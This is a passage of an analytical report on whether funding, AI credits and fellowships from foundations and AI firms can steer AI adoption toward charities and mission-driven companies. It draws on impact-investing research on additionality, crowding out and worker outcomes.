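# Can steering AI adoption toward beneficial firms change outcomes?

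## What steering AI adoption means and who is trying it

Steering AI adoption means helping organisations with a social purpose adopt artificial intelligence, in the hope of changing what people use it for. Foundations, investors and the companies that build AI models all do this. The practice is new, and two American programmes launched since September 2025 are good examples.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, opened the People-First AI Fund with $50 million. Nearly 3,000 community organisations applied. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 208 non-profits shared $40.5 million in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. The other $9.5 million went to a short list of organisations, most of them in health. One of these, Dollar For, helps low-income patients apply to have their medical bills forgiven.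 It has cleared more than $150 million of debt and hopes to reach $1 billion with the help of AI.

The foundation committed a second $50 million for 2026. On October 1 it named 163 non-profits as recipients, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). They are in 35 states and Washington, D.C., and work in community services, local arts or local news. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which gives free legal help in one California county, is piloting AI for client intake. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable.

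The fund attaches few conditions. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* required most applicants for the 2026 round to have charitable status, a yearly budget between $500,000 and $10 million, and a genuine interest in exploring AI. They needed no experience with AI, and their choice of AI provider did not affect the decision. Grants are unrestricted, except those to organizations that pass the money on to others. Grantees with unrestricted funding can spend it on rent or salaries and need not use any AI tool.

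Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Corps in June 2026 with $150 million to place 1,000 early-career fellows in at least 400 non-profits. Fellows learn to use Claude, then spend a year working full-time for a host organisation on a salary of $85,000. Their employer is CodePath, a non-profit that teaches computer science to college students. Social Finance, a non-profit investment adviser, handles measurement and evaluation.

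A host can take up to four fellows. According to Anthropic's *Prospective Hosts*, it also receives a one-time grant of $10,000 and up to $2,500 in Claude access per fellow. In return, the host supplies a supervisor, a laptop, access to its data and a plan for continuing the work after the year ends. The host owns whatever the fellow builds. The budget works out at $150,000 per fellow, with more than half going to salary and less than 2 per cent to Claude access, so the programme mainly pays for people's time.

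Anthropic scheduled about 100 fellows to start on October 19, 2026, another 300 on March 8, 2027 and the last 600 in August 2027, according to its *Prospective Fellows*. CodePath, on its page *AI-Native Applied Engineering Courses & Career Acceleration*, is taking applications for the August group until February 28, 2027.

A Claude Corps host must be a customer of Claude for Nonprofits, Anthropic's discounted subscription. Anthropic also looks for "readiness for AI adoption", meaning a clear appetite for using AI and some early ideas about where it could help. Applicants describe how they use AI now and what training their staff have had on Anthropic's *Claude Corps Host Organization Application*, though beginners are welcome. If too many organisations qualify, Anthropic defers the surplus to the next cohort, and evaluators could use the deferred organisations as a comparison group.

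A charity can subscribe and then apply, so the customer rule does not exclude newcomers. But every host that meets the rule has some access to Claude before its fellow arrives. This is slightly at odds with Social Finance's hope of bringing AI tools to organisations that "might not otherwise have access to them".

Similar work is happening outside the United States. The Agency Fund, a philanthropic funder, started an accelerator in 2025 with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. It announced seven organisations for the second round in 2026, most of them working in Africa or India. Engineers, behavioural scientists and product managers join each grantee's team and build in two-week sprints. Living Goods, which supports community health workers in Kenya and Uganda, wants an AI agent to send them routine feedback so that supervisors can focus on urgent cases.

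Other funders have somewhat different aims. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation have announced a $50 million partnership to help cities use AI in public services. In September, Humanity AI (2026), a philanthropic initiative, opened a $10 million call for community-led projects. It gives priority to projects built on open models, which anyone can download. It will also fund efforts to challenge AI that serves communities badly, which is a way to steer AI without spreading it.

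### Three levers

These programmes use three distinct methods: investing in firms, giving them money or AI credits, and training their staff.

An investor buys shares in a company or lends to it, and expects the money back. An *impact investor* seeks a social result as well as a financial return. In November 2022 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, announced an impact fund called Mozilla Ventures. The fund began with $35 million for young companies whose products advance values such as privacy and transparency, and it later invested in Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds language technology for African languages. A *conventional investor*, such as a pension fund, seeks only a financial return and would buy the same shares only if it expected them to rise. Investors cannot buy shares in most of the organisations in the People-First AI Fund or Claude Corps, because charities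 have no shares to sell. Investment may still play a part later, since Anthropic has asked Social Finance to build a longer-term financial vehicle for expanding Claude Corps.

Grants and credits do not have to be repaid. Credits are more restricted than cash. A food bank can spend cash on a driver's wages, but it can spend Claude credits only on Claude, which also ties credits more closely to the funder's commercial interest. An unrestricted grant gives the grantee the most freedom and the funder the least assurance that the grantee will adopt AI.

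Training addresses a lack of skills and staff time. Social Finance's *Claude Corps* argues that many mission-driven organisations "don't have the staff or technical capacity to adopt AI". If that is the obstacle, more credits will go unused. If the obstacle is a board that distrusts the technology, or client records too messy for software to read, a fellow may help but a short course probably won't. Claude Corps and the Agency Fund both combine several kinds of support. Claude Corps mainly provides a trained person, plus a little cash and some credits. If such a programme succeeds, it will be hard to tell which part was responsible.

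### How large the programmes are

The People-First AI Fund and Claude Corps total $250 million, spread over more than one year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. At that rate, they would spend $250 million about every three hours.

The comparison is loose, because data centres serve charities as well as banks, and a grant to a legal aid clinic does not compete with a data centre. But the programmes are also small relative to their funders' resources. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put the foundation's stake in OpenAI at roughly $130 billion, so both years of the People-First AI Fund together amount to less than 0.1 per cent of that stake. The foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion over a year across all its programmes,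 and the fund's $50 million for 2026 is 5 per cent of that.

At this size, the volume of support alone is unlikely to change the overall mix of AI use. A visible effect would have to come from large gains in each organisation or from others copying what worked. Anthropic openly hopes others will copy the programme. It presents Claude Corps as a possible foundation for "something much larger" and plans to release some of the programme's technology so that others can build similar schemes.

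### The hoped-for chain

All of these programmes are based on the reasoning that support leads to adoption, adoption leads to AI being used differently than it otherwise would be, and those different uses lead to better outcomes for people. Each step can fail separately, and a few terms are enough to describe how.

*AI adoption* is an organisation's regular use of AI in its work, not just its access to AI. For example, a clinic that buys ten Claude licences has adopted AI only once its staff use Claude regularly, such as every week to sort incoming calls.

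A *mission-driven organisation* is a charity, a social enterprise or a company with a stated social purpose beyond profit. CareMessage, another People-First grantee, is a social enterprise that sends health advice by text message to low-income patients. In practice, the two American programmes select largely by legal form, as both ask for 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities. This test is convenient but crude, because it can admit a charity that uses AI badly and exclude an ordinary software company that uses it very well. There is also a dispute about who should decide which organisations count. In Gamboa (2026), *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, argues that AI companies cannot define their own altruistic mandate and that the public has to do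 it.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the support. Gamboa reports that StriveTogether, a Cincinnati non-profit that will host two Claude Corps fellows, already uses AI to analyse data on its programmes. Its chief executive hopes the fellows will help to standardise that use across a network in 27 states. So the right comparison for StriveTogether is a version of itself that uses AI less consistently. Comparing it with a charity that has never used AI would overstate the effect of Claude Corps.

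*Additionality* is the part of a result that would not have occurred without the support. If a grant pays for a translation tool that a housing charity was about to buy from its own budget, the adoption has no additionality, though whatever the charity does with the money it saved might. *Relabelling* means presenting an activity as impact when it was going ahead anyway. An investor does this by joining a funding round that other buyers would have filled on the same terms, then reporting the company's patients or pupils as its own achievement. This can happen without anyone lying, since the investor did put in money and the company did serve those people.

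A *selection effect* is a difference that exists because the funder picked organisations that were already different. Adalat AI, which supplies courts with transcription and translation, was already working in more than 4,000 Indian courtrooms when the Agency Fund announced it as a member of the 2026 cohort. Comparing Adalat AI with an average legal charity at the end of the year would mostly measure how well the Agency Fund chooses organisations. A *treatment effect* is a difference that the support caused, which in this case is whatever Adalat AI achieves because engineers from the accelerator joined its team.

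The same caution applies to a result the OpenAI Foundation reported when it announced its 2026 grants. The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, using AI to support its back-office work, helped partner schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and triple the number of students receiving mental health services. This is some evidence that AI can help a mission-driven organisation, but it is not evidence about the effect of the 2026 grant, which came afterwards.

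The last three terms concern people outside the programme. *Crowding out* is the withdrawal of other money, staff or effort in response to the support. For example, a local donor might give elsewhere after reading that a charity has won a large grant from the OpenAI Foundation. *Displacement* is the output that rivals lose because a supported organisation grows, as when a tutoring company with a new AI system wins pupils from a competitor. The *net effect* is the change in outcomes across society after subtracting the counterfactual, crowding out and displacement. In the tutoring case, that means comparing what all the pupils in the town learn with what they would have learned without the funding.

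### A formula for the net effect

A single expression holds the links together:

Net effect = (1 − c) × N × (p1 − p0) × (bM − d × bR)

N is the number of organisations that receive support. p1 is the chance that a supported organisation adopts AI, and p0 is the chance that it would have done so without support, so p1 − p0 is the additionality of the adoption. c is the share of the support that crowding out offsets. It is zero if everyone else carries on as before, and one if other funders withdraw as much as the programme provides.

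The last bracket represents the value of adoption. In it, bM is the benefit to society from one mission-driven adopter, d is how much rival output each unit of the adopter's output displaces, and bR is the benefit that the displaced output would have produced, on the same scale as bM. The value of d is probably close to zero for a food bank in a county with unmet need, but it could be large for a company that sells to customers who already have a supplier.

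Because the terms multiply, the net effect is zero if any one of them is zero. For example, a programme that supports admirable organisations has a high bM but no net effect if all of them would have adopted AI anyway. The last bracket can be negative if the rivals that shrink were doing more good than the adopter that grows. Programmes can count N easily, and with some effort they can get p1 by counting the supported organisations that end up using AI. Estimating p0, c or d is harder because it requires a comparison with organisations or markets that the support did not reach.

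The formula also implies a tradeoff in choosing whom to help. A funder who looks for readiness will find organisations with a high p1, but they tend to have a high p0 as well. Organisations that have never considered AI have a low p0, and perhaps a low p1 too, particularly if the money comes without any obligation to use AI. The best candidates are the organisations in between that would adopt AI only with support. bM should be the benefit from those organisations, which may well be smaller than the benefit from the enthusiasts in funders' announcements.

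The expression leaves out three things. It treats adoption as a yes-or-no event, so it doesn't count the gain when a charity like StriveTogether, which already uses AI, learns to use it better. It has no term for time, so it leaves out any value in speeding up beneficial uses. It also leaves out good that has nothing to do with the recipient's use of AI, such as an unrestricted grant that keeps a newsroom open for another year, or a fellow who leaves Claude Corps with a better career. Those may be excellent reasons to fund the programmes, but they would be reasons to fund newsrooms and first jobs whether or not AI was involved.

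## When a funder can change what a firm does

The main theoretical objection to steering firms by investing in them is that a conventional investor would otherwise have bought the same shares, leaving the company with the same money and plans. The objection holds only if profit-seeking capital is so abundant that a sound business can always find investors.

Suppose a small health software company can deploy AI for either billing or diagnosis. Billing would earn a profit of 10 and have no social value. Diagnosis would earn 6 and be worth 8 to patients. Conventional investors prefer billing, although diagnosis is worth more in total (14 against 10). A funder who covers the difference of 4 in profit, on condition that the company chooses diagnosis, creates 8 in social value.

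Another company has already committed to diagnosis and is selling shares at the market price. A funder who buys them gets a fair return, but patients gain nothing, because another investor would have paid the same price and the diagnosis work would have gone ahead. The two investments would look much the same in the funder's annual report.

### Narrow and broad mandates

Oehmke and Opp (2024) formalize this reasoning in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*. In their model, an entrepreneur with some money chooses between a clean and a dirty technology that bring in the same revenue. The clean one costs more to install, so it earns investors less, but it is better for society because it does less harm to other people. The paper's main example is pollution. The choice between diagnosis and billing has a similar structure, but it involves a benefit gained rather than a harm avoided.

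The entrepreneur needs outside money, which is where the financing constraint comes in. Investors cannot see how hard the entrepreneur works. If they took all the income, the entrepreneur would have no reason to make an effort, so they have to leave some of it behind. Oehmke and Opp call this amount ξ for each unit of output. If a unit earns a profit of π, investors who insist on breaking even will leave ξ − π of its cost for the entrepreneur to pay. So an entrepreneur with assets of A can build a firm no larger than this:

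Largest scale = A / (ξ − π)

Suppose ξ is 16, the founder of the software company has 30, and there are customers for at most five units of either product. Each unit of billing takes 16 − 10 = 6 of the founder's own money, so the founder can afford all five and make a profit of 50. Each unit of diagnosis takes 16 − 6 = 10, so the founder can afford only three and make a profit of 18. Conventional finance favours billing because it earns more per unit and can also grow larger. A founder with a mild conscience might choose diagnosis, the clean technology, when spending only personal savings, then switch to billing, the dirty one, once outside money is available.

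If a fund that cares about social costs enters the market with what Oehmke and Opp call a narrow mandate, its managers count only the harm done by companies in their own portfolio. They can keep that figure at zero by never buying a polluter. The fund breaks even and its carbon footprint looks excellent, but the polluters raise money from conventional investors, and every firm chooses the same technology, at the same scale, as it would have without the fund.

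Under a broad mandate (the paper's term is "impact mandate"), the managers compare the harm a firm does with the harm it would do if they didn't invest. Selling a polluter no longer improves their score, so they have a reason to pay for a change. If they put enough weight on social costs, they offer the entrepreneur better terms than any conventional investor would, provided the firm uses the clean technology. The entrepreneur will refuse unless the deal is worth at least as much as staying dirty. For the software company, the fund has to match the 50 the founder could have made from billing. It finances five units of diagnosis at a loss of 4 each, so it loses 20 in total, while patients gain 40.

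In this model, the fund has to lose money to change the firm's choice, because conventional investors already finance every arrangement that breaks even. The presence of those investors also helps by increasing the amount of diagnosis the fund must support. The founder could have built five units of billing with their money, so the fund has to support five units of diagnosis to win the founder over, which is more than conventional investors would have financed.

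The funder also has to hold the company to its promise. Oehmke and Opp suggest a green bond with a clause naming the technology, or voting shares sold at a premium, while conventional investors buy ordinary bonds or non-voting shares. Their model assumes that both parties can observe which technology the company uses. That assumption is reasonable for a factory but harder to justify for AI, since the same system might sort both medical scans and invoices. The People-First AI Fund's unrestricted grants contain no such clause, so a profit-driven founder would take the money and stay in billing. The omission matters less for a charity, because its staff probably prefer diagnosis already, but in that case the grant didn't cause their choice.

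One result changes when the aim is to create a benefit. A narrow fund can avoid blame for pollution by not investing in polluters, but it gets credit for diagnoses only if it invests in a company that provides them. In an appendix, Oehmke and Opp show that a narrow fund may therefore pay for a social good that would not otherwise exist. This makes the narrow mandate less hopeless for AI funders, most of whom seek benefits. But if committed diagnosis companies are for sale at the market price, a narrow fund can claim the same 8 without paying the 4, and it would presumably buy those companies first.

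### Ranking firms by what the money changes

A fund with limited money also needs to choose among firms. Oehmke and Opp propose a social profitability index (SPI), which divides the fund's gain from reforming a firm, net of its financial loss, by the capital it has to put in. When the entrepreneur cares only about profit and the fund counts all of the social cost, the index is:

SPI = (Δφ − Δπ) / (Δπ + λ × min{pR − ξ, kD − A/K̄})

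- Δφ is the harm avoided per unit when the firm switches technology, or in the software example the benefit gained.
- Δπ is the profit given up per unit.
- λ is the share of the investors' income that the fund has to own, either to control the technology or because its own backers want some financial return.
- The expression after "min" is the value, per unit, of the income that the firm signs over to all its outside investors. It is the smaller of two amounts. One is pR − ξ, the most that the firm can credibly promise, where p is the chance of success and R is the revenue if it succeeds. The other is kD − A/K̄, the outside money it would need to run the dirty technology at full scale, where kD is the cost of a dirty unit and K̄ is the largest useful scale.

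If the fund needs no stake in the software company, λ is zero and the index is (8 − 4) / 4 = 1, so each dollar spent brings one dollar of social value beyond its cost. If the fund also had to buy a stake costing 12 per unit, the index would fall to 4 / 16 = 0.25, because the stake, though fairly priced, ties up money the fund could have used to reform another firm.

A heavy polluter can score very well on the index, but a firm that would have chosen the clean technology anyway scores zero. The score rises with the entrepreneur's concern for society, because a sympathetic entrepreneur needs less persuading, then drops abruptly to zero at the point where the entrepreneur would choose the clean technology without help. The ideal target is therefore a company that is almost willing to go clean on its own, and a funder may struggle to distinguish it from one that is already willing but still wants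 the money.

Oehmke and Opp avoid this problem by assuming that the fund can observe the founder's preferences. In practice, the promise of money may change behaviour before any money arrives. ScienceBlog's *The paradox of green finance when good intentions stall reform* describes research on owners who put off a costly clean-up because socially motivated buyers will pay more for a company that has not yet reformed. A software company might likewise delay its diagnosis product for a year to qualify for the 4.

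### When social investors bid against each other

Oehmke and Opp's model has only one fund. *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) studies competition among investors to own socially valuable companies. Funds without an explicit impact mandate bid against funds that have one, which lowers both impact and returns.

The company that has already committed to diagnosis is worth 6 to a conventional investor. If two social investors want it, they might push the price up to 9. The extra 3 goes to the seller without benefiting patients, and the winner has 3 less to spend on a company that is still doing billing.

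The high price can encourage founders to start diagnosis companies, but only if it is high enough. A founder who can sell a billing company for 10 will not switch to diagnosis for 9. At 11 the founder would switch, but the investors would have paid a premium of 5 for a change that a direct deal could have bought for 4.

Green and Roth identify strategies that give both higher impact and higher returns than the most common forms of social investing. This is compatible with the loss that Oehmke and Opp's model requires, because Green and Roth compare these strategies with what other social investors do, not with what purely profit-seeking investors do. In the example, a funder can improve both impact and returns by leaving the committed company to conventional buyers and putting the saved premium of 3 towards the 4 that changes what a firm does.

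They also conclude that a firm can sometimes have more impact by raising its profitability than by raising its social value directly. This can happen, for example, when social capital is scarce. Suppose two identical software companies are both in billing, and a funder has only 4 to spend. The first company can improve its diagnosis product. If it raises the product's social value by 5, from 8 to 13, it still needs the funder's 4 to switch, the second company stays in billing, and total social value is 13. If it instead raises the product's profit by 5, from 6 to 11, diagnosis is more profitable than billing without any help. The funder's 4 can then go to the second company, and total social value is 16.

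The ranking depends on the funder being short of money. With 8 to spend, the funder could support both companies in either case, and the more valuable product would come out ahead, 21 to 16. But social capital is usually scarce, so AI in the back office may do more good than it appears to. The Rural Opportunity Institute's partner schools, which doubled their Medicaid revenue, may now need less from donors, who could support somebody else. The parallel is only partial, because Medicaid money also comes from a limited public budget.

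### Do impact funds give up returns?

Self-interested investors will rarely back a fund that is expected to lose money, because each would rather enjoy the result while others bear the loss. In Oehmke and Opp's model, a purely self-interested investor contributes only if their own share of the social benefit is at least Δπ / Δφ. For the software company this is 4 / 8, so a single investor would have to receive half of the benefit to patients. The remaining possible backers are governments, groups that can coordinate, and people who get satisfaction from having done their part. An AI company is a slightly different case because some of the benefit may come back to it as sales.

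Some investors seem to accept lower returns. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 conventional venture capital and growth funds launched between 1995 and 2014. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points less a year, after adjusting for factors such as launch year, size, industry and region. The estimate is imprecise. Only 76 of the impact funds had data on annual returns, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about nine points.

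The raw averages were further apart, at 3.7 per cent for impact funds and 11.6 per cent for conventional ones, but the medians were much closer, at 6.4 and 7.4 per cent. A few conventional funds made very large profits in the dot-com boom, when there were hardly any impact funds, although Barber and colleagues found similar results for funds launched since 2000.

Investors whose funds returned little may have expected more. To test whether investors knowingly gave up money, Barber and colleagues estimated the return that each fund's record would have led them to expect, then examined which funds they chose. Investors accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower for an impact fund. Development organisations, banks, insurers and public pension funds were among the most willing to do so. But banks may have been seeking goodwill from regulators, since American law encourages them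 to invest in local communities.

Investors showed no reliable willingness to accept lower returns from funds focused on social infrastructure, which includes health and education. The samples are small, but investors may see the companies in these funds as ordinary opportunities for profit. If so, the replacement argument is strongest in two of the fields where AI funders are most active.

Other researchers dispute how large the sacrifice is. Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2024), in *The risk and return of impact investing funds*, found that impact funds are less exposed to stock market swings than comparable private funds. Investors normally accept a lower return for lower risk, so a gap in raw returns may partly reflect the impact funds' lower risk. Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital* (2024) describes the funds in that study, 94 of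 them with cash-flow data, as performing on a par with venture capital. According to Pioneers Post's *Private impact fundraising nosedives from 2022 to 2024* (2026), the data firm PitchBook also finds that impact and conventional funds perform similarly at the median, though the best and worst impact funds each trail their conventional counterparts.

Even if the 4.7-point loss were certain, it would not prove impact, because Barber and colleagues measured returns, not what the companies did with the money. A fund can lose money by changing a firm's choice, as in Oehmke and Opp's model, but also by picking badly, charging high fees or paying 9 for a company worth 6. A fund that accepts worse terms may also just be making its co-investors richer. Expecting full market returns is stronger evidence that a fund is not changing much, at least where capital is abundant.

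### Where capital is not abundant

An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues similarly that an impact investment must give an enterprise cheaper capital than ordinary markets would. That test works well for a company with several funding offers, but less well for one with no offers from ordinary markets, which may be true of many small AI adopters.

Conventional money might not fully replace social money, even in large markets. In a model of the US economy, Jack Favilukis and co-authors found that an investment mandate can achieve at least half its intended shift in capital with hardly any change in firms' financing costs. The favoured sector's share of capital rises by 4 per cent in the long run. Such a mandate has to cover a substantial part of the market, so the result gives little reason to think a fund could shift capital by buying shares in a few AI companies.

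The financing constraint matters more for small firms. Suppose the founder of the company already committed to diagnosis again has 30. The company can build three units, although there are customers for five. Capital is plentiful, but no conventional investor would break even on the fourth unit. A grant of 20 would let the founder build all five and add 16 in social value. Oehmke and Opp derive this kind of subsidy when they ask what an ideal government would do for a clean firm that cannot grow.

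This company would still score zero on their index, because the main model concerns avoided harm, and a clean firm avoids no extra pollution by growing. That score is too low for mission-driven organisations, because a funder can achieve something by helping a committed organisation expand, provided the money comes on better terms than the market offers. Buying its shares at the market price still achieves nothing. Converting the billing company would have gained more, 40 for the same 20, but the funder would then have to check for years that the company kept its word.

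Charities fit the model even less well. Free legal help makes no profit, so no conventional investor would fund Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance if the OpenAI Foundation didn't. Another donor might, so the evidence on crowding out is more relevant here than evidence about capital markets. If a charity's main constraint is staff time, as the design of Claude Corps assumes, cheaper capital helps only when the charity can use it to hire someone.

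If conventional investors have not looked at a company, a funder could earn a full return on it and still change what happens. Checking a small deal can cost nearly as much as checking a large one, so a big fund may ignore a sound company that needs $200,000. Distance has a similar effect. In Barber and colleagues' data, 23 per cent of impact funds focused on Africa, compared with 2 per cent of conventional funds. Mozilla Ventures' investment in Lelapa AI made a difference if other investors had overlooked South African language technology, but made little if another fund was ready to buy the same shares at the same price.

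A funder who makes this argument should be able to explain why other investors missed the opportunity. It is easier to believe that they overlooked a clinic network in rural Kenya than a diagnosis start-up in San Francisco. Cole and co-authors have collected data on who funds what, which can be used to measure how often impact investors go where others will not.

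## Whether impact investors add anything or relabel deals

Impact investors mostly join deals that conventional investors are also joining, which is the main reason to doubt that they add anything. *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023) compared the companies each group backs and found limited support for the idea that impact investors reach companies that could not have raised money elsewhere. But the companies impact investors back do differ from those conventional investors usually choose, and census records suggest that these companies also hire and pay people differently after the investment.

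### Where impact investors put their money

Cole and colleagues began with 2,747 names from lists of impact investors and kept the 445 whose websites set out a clear social aim. After they dropped investors without usable records in PitchBook, a database of private deals, 277 remained. According to Jason Rittenberg's review of the study for SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, these 277 had backed 6,066 companies, of which 2,949 had only impact investors and 3,117 had conventional investors as well. The comparison group was 204,640 companies with conventional investors only.

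Companies with impact investors tended to be in poorer, less densely populated places, and those with no conventional investors differed most. They were more often in consumer staples, finance or property, and less often in information technology or health care. They were also more likely to be among the first 10 to 40 companies in their industry to raise money. Early companies are riskier, so impact investors seem willing to take risks that others avoid.

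Impact investors may also be more patient. An investor usually gets money back through an exit, which in this study means a stock market listing, a merger or an acquisition. Companies with only impact investors took 16 months longer to reach an exit than companies with only conventional investors, and were about 40 per cent less likely to reach one. Companies with both kinds of investor took as long as those with only impact investors, but reached an exit as often as those with only conventional investors. That looks more like patience than difficulty selling the companies, which could by itself explain the figures for companies with only impact investors.

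A portfolio that differs from those of conventional investors is weak evidence of additionality. American venture capital clusters in Silicon Valley, New York and Boston, as Rittenberg notes, so almost any investor who works elsewhere will hold companies in less crowded and less wealthy places. AI funds in particular may struggle to add anything, because they will probably buy many software and health businesses, where conventional investors are comparatively active.

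### Who else was in the deal

To estimate additionality, Cole and colleagues checked whether conventional investors joined the same funding rounds as impact investors. They assumed that if one did, another conventional investor could have taken the impact investor's place. About 60 per cent of the impact investors' rounds included at least one conventional investor. Only 7 per cent of impact investors never shared a round with one, and 15 per cent always did.

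Cole and colleagues used a network analysis to map which investors appear in the same deals. They found some impact investors who shared funding rounds with conventional investors only occasionally and otherwise behaved quite differently from them. Counting this group as well, about 12 per cent of the impact investors, or roughly 33 of the 277, seem to fund what others would not.

Rittenberg argues that a conventional investor's presence in a deal doesn't show whether an impact investor added anything. The deal might not have closed without the impact investor, who may have led the round or given the company more time.

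Suppose the software company from the previous section needs $1 million to launch its diagnosis product. A conventional investor puts in $600,000 and an impact investor puts in $400,000. If another conventional investor would have supplied the $400,000, the impact investor added nothing. If the company would have launched on a smaller scale with $600,000, the impact investor added $400,000. If the conventional investor would not have invested unless the full $1 million was raised, the impact investor made the full $1 million possible. The co-investment test scores all three cases as zero.

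The test can also be too generous, because a round with only impact investors counts as additional even if a conventional investor bid and lost. In the earlier example, the social investors who bid up the price of the committed diagnosis company would look additional only because they overpaid.

The 12 per cent is a share of investors, not of deals. If 60 per cent of rounds included a conventional investor, 40 per cent did not. An impact investor who shares six deals out of ten with conventional investors can fail the test even if nobody else would have funded the other four. The finding shows that very few impact investors regularly invest where conventional investors are absent, but not that 88 per cent of impact investors' money changes nothing.

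Impact investors might also add something by leading conventional investors to places they would otherwise ignore. Cole and colleagues tested this with an event study, comparing where conventional investors put their money before and after an impact investor they had previously worked with raised a new fund to pay for more deals. If the impact investor were leading them, they should have put more money into poorer or less populated areas after the fund was raised. Their choices did not change significantly.

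Rittenberg replies that the test detects only changes in location. It would miss a conventional investor who learned to back newer industries or to wait longer for an exit. It would also miss one who followed an impact investor into a single good deal and then invested as before.

SSTI has a stake in the argument, because several of its members are among the 277 investors and opponents of publicly supported funds could use the result against them. The objection to the co-investment test is still sound. Rittenberg also complains that the sample includes few publicly supported funds, though this would matter less to someone deciding whether to trust a private impact fund.

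Some people in the industry accept the finding. The Private Capital Research Institute's *The Measurement of Impact Investors in an Age of Skepticism* summarises a discussion between fund managers and Ben Roth, one of the researchers. The managers found the results understandable because it is hard to grow an impact fund without sharing deals and aiming for market returns. Many funds accept lower returns at first but later stop doing so. The managers also thought that an impact investor could help a company by bringing in richer investors, but the event study did not find this effect, at least for location.

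Kohl (2026), in *The Role of ESG Narratives and Mandatory ESG Fund Disclosure*, similarly reports that private impact funds promising investors both impact and good returns generally meet their return targets but deliver less impact than they promised. Impact Europe's *If we want impact matter it must be additional* takes the opposite view, citing data from a European consortium that indicate most impact investors are additional. Impact Europe is a network of impact investors, so it has a stake in the answer.

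### What companies do after the investment

An impact investor might still change how a company behaves, even if the company could have raised the money elsewhere. But Cole and colleagues found that employees' ratings of their employers fell after an impact investor arrived, much as they do after a conventional investment.

*Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes* (Lerner, Lithell and Phillips, 2025) uses much better data on workers. It starts from the same collection of companies as Cole and colleagues, and Josh Lerner worked on both studies. It links the American companies to confidential census records, which cover each firm's size and revenue and each worker's earnings.

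The study matched each company that had an impact investor with up to five companies that had venture capital and up to five that had no professional investor, based on industry, size, age and recent growth. It used the narrowest industry category that gave a good match, so a new-car dealer would ideally be compared with another new-car dealer. The final sample had 700 companies with impact investors, 2,000 with venture capital and 4,600 with neither. It excludes the youngest start-ups, because a company had to be in at least its third year when it received the investment.

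| | Impact investor | Venture capital only | No professional investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in a disadvantaged area | 31% | 18% | 23% |
| New recruits who are Black or Hispanic | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| New recruits without college education | 38% | 31% | 42% |
| New recruits' typical past earnings, per year | $27,700 | $34,300 | $20,900 |

Companies backed by impact investors hired more people from the groups those investors say they want to help than venture-backed companies did, but companies with no professional investor hired even more. After adjusting for industry, state and other differences, Lerner and colleagues found that recruits at impact-backed companies looked much like recruits at companies with no professional investor, while recruits at venture-backed companies differed from both.

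The benefit depends on what the company would have done without the impact investor. If it would have taken venture capital instead, the impact investor may have kept it from hiring the way venture-backed companies do. If it would have had no investor, it would probably have hired the same kinds of people, but fewer of them.

In the four years after the investment, employment, payroll and revenue rose by 18 to 21 per cent at companies with impact investors and by 22 to 28 per cent at venture-backed companies, both relative to the unfunded companies. Part of that gap may come from the size of the investment. The average first round raised $2.8 million when an impact investor took part and $5.4 million when only venture capitalists did. The make-up of the workforce changed less. Relative to the unfunded companies, the share of women rose by 1.2 percentage points, from about 32 per cent, and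 the share of Black or Hispanic workers by 0.7 points.

Lerner and colleagues also followed the pay of people who already worked at each company. Relative to similar workers at unfunded companies, the three highest earners gained 3.0 per cent at impact-backed companies and 6.7 per cent at venture-backed ones. Other workers as a group gained about the same at both, 3.1 and 3.2 per cent respectively. Pay became more equal under impact investors than under venture capitalists because managers got smaller rises. Black and Hispanic workers, however, gained more under impact investors, about 2.3 per cent against 1.6 per cent.

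Lerner and colleagues say they do not claim the investors caused any of these changes. Impact funds may have picked companies that already planned to hire disadvantaged workers. Hiring jumped soon after the investment, with little sign of a trend beforehand, but companies often raise money because they are about to hire. The impact group also included every company with an impact investor, even those that had venture capital as well, so some of the group's growth may be due to venture capitalists.

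### Sincere goals and replaceable money

Lerner and colleagues conclude that impact investors are pursuing real social goals, while Cole and colleagues find that other investors would have funded most of the same deals. Both can be right, even about the same company, because an investor with real social goals can still fund a company that others would have funded anyway.

A fund that wants to create jobs in poor towns might buy shares in a software company that is about to open an office in one, alongside a venture capital firm attracted by the company's profits. If the office opens and hires local people, the company would count in favour of impact investors in Lerner and colleagues' data. But if the venture capital firm would have paid for everything, those jobs would have existed without the fund.

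A similar pattern appears among funds that buy shares in large listed companies. Davidson Heath and co-authors found that socially responsible funds choose companies with less pollution, safer workplaces and more satisfied employees, but do little to change them. The funds rarely tried to influence companies through shareholder proposals, and companies did not significantly change their behaviour even when an outside event brought more money into such funds. In this report's terms, that is a selection effect without a treatment effect. Private investors usually have more power over a company than the holder of a few listed shares, so the result is only weak evidence about them.

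Private investors can also write their goals into a contract. *Contracts with (Social) benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2021) studies how impact funds do this. Few of these funds tie managers' pay directly to impact, and most keep the usual financial incentives. Economic theory predicts that impact will suffer when managers earn a bonus only for profit, which is a reason to pay for impact as well or weaken the reward for profit. The funds instead put impact into their contracts in other ways and adjust how they are governed. Funds with higher profit goals tend to have tighter terms on both profit and impact.

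New Private Markets' *How to bake impact into the paperwork* reports that two of the researchers, Jessica Jeffers and Anne Tucker, looked at 207 contracts and found no evidence of "widespread greenwashing". This is further evidence that impact investors are sincere, since investors who only wanted a good story would have little reason to negotiate impact terms.

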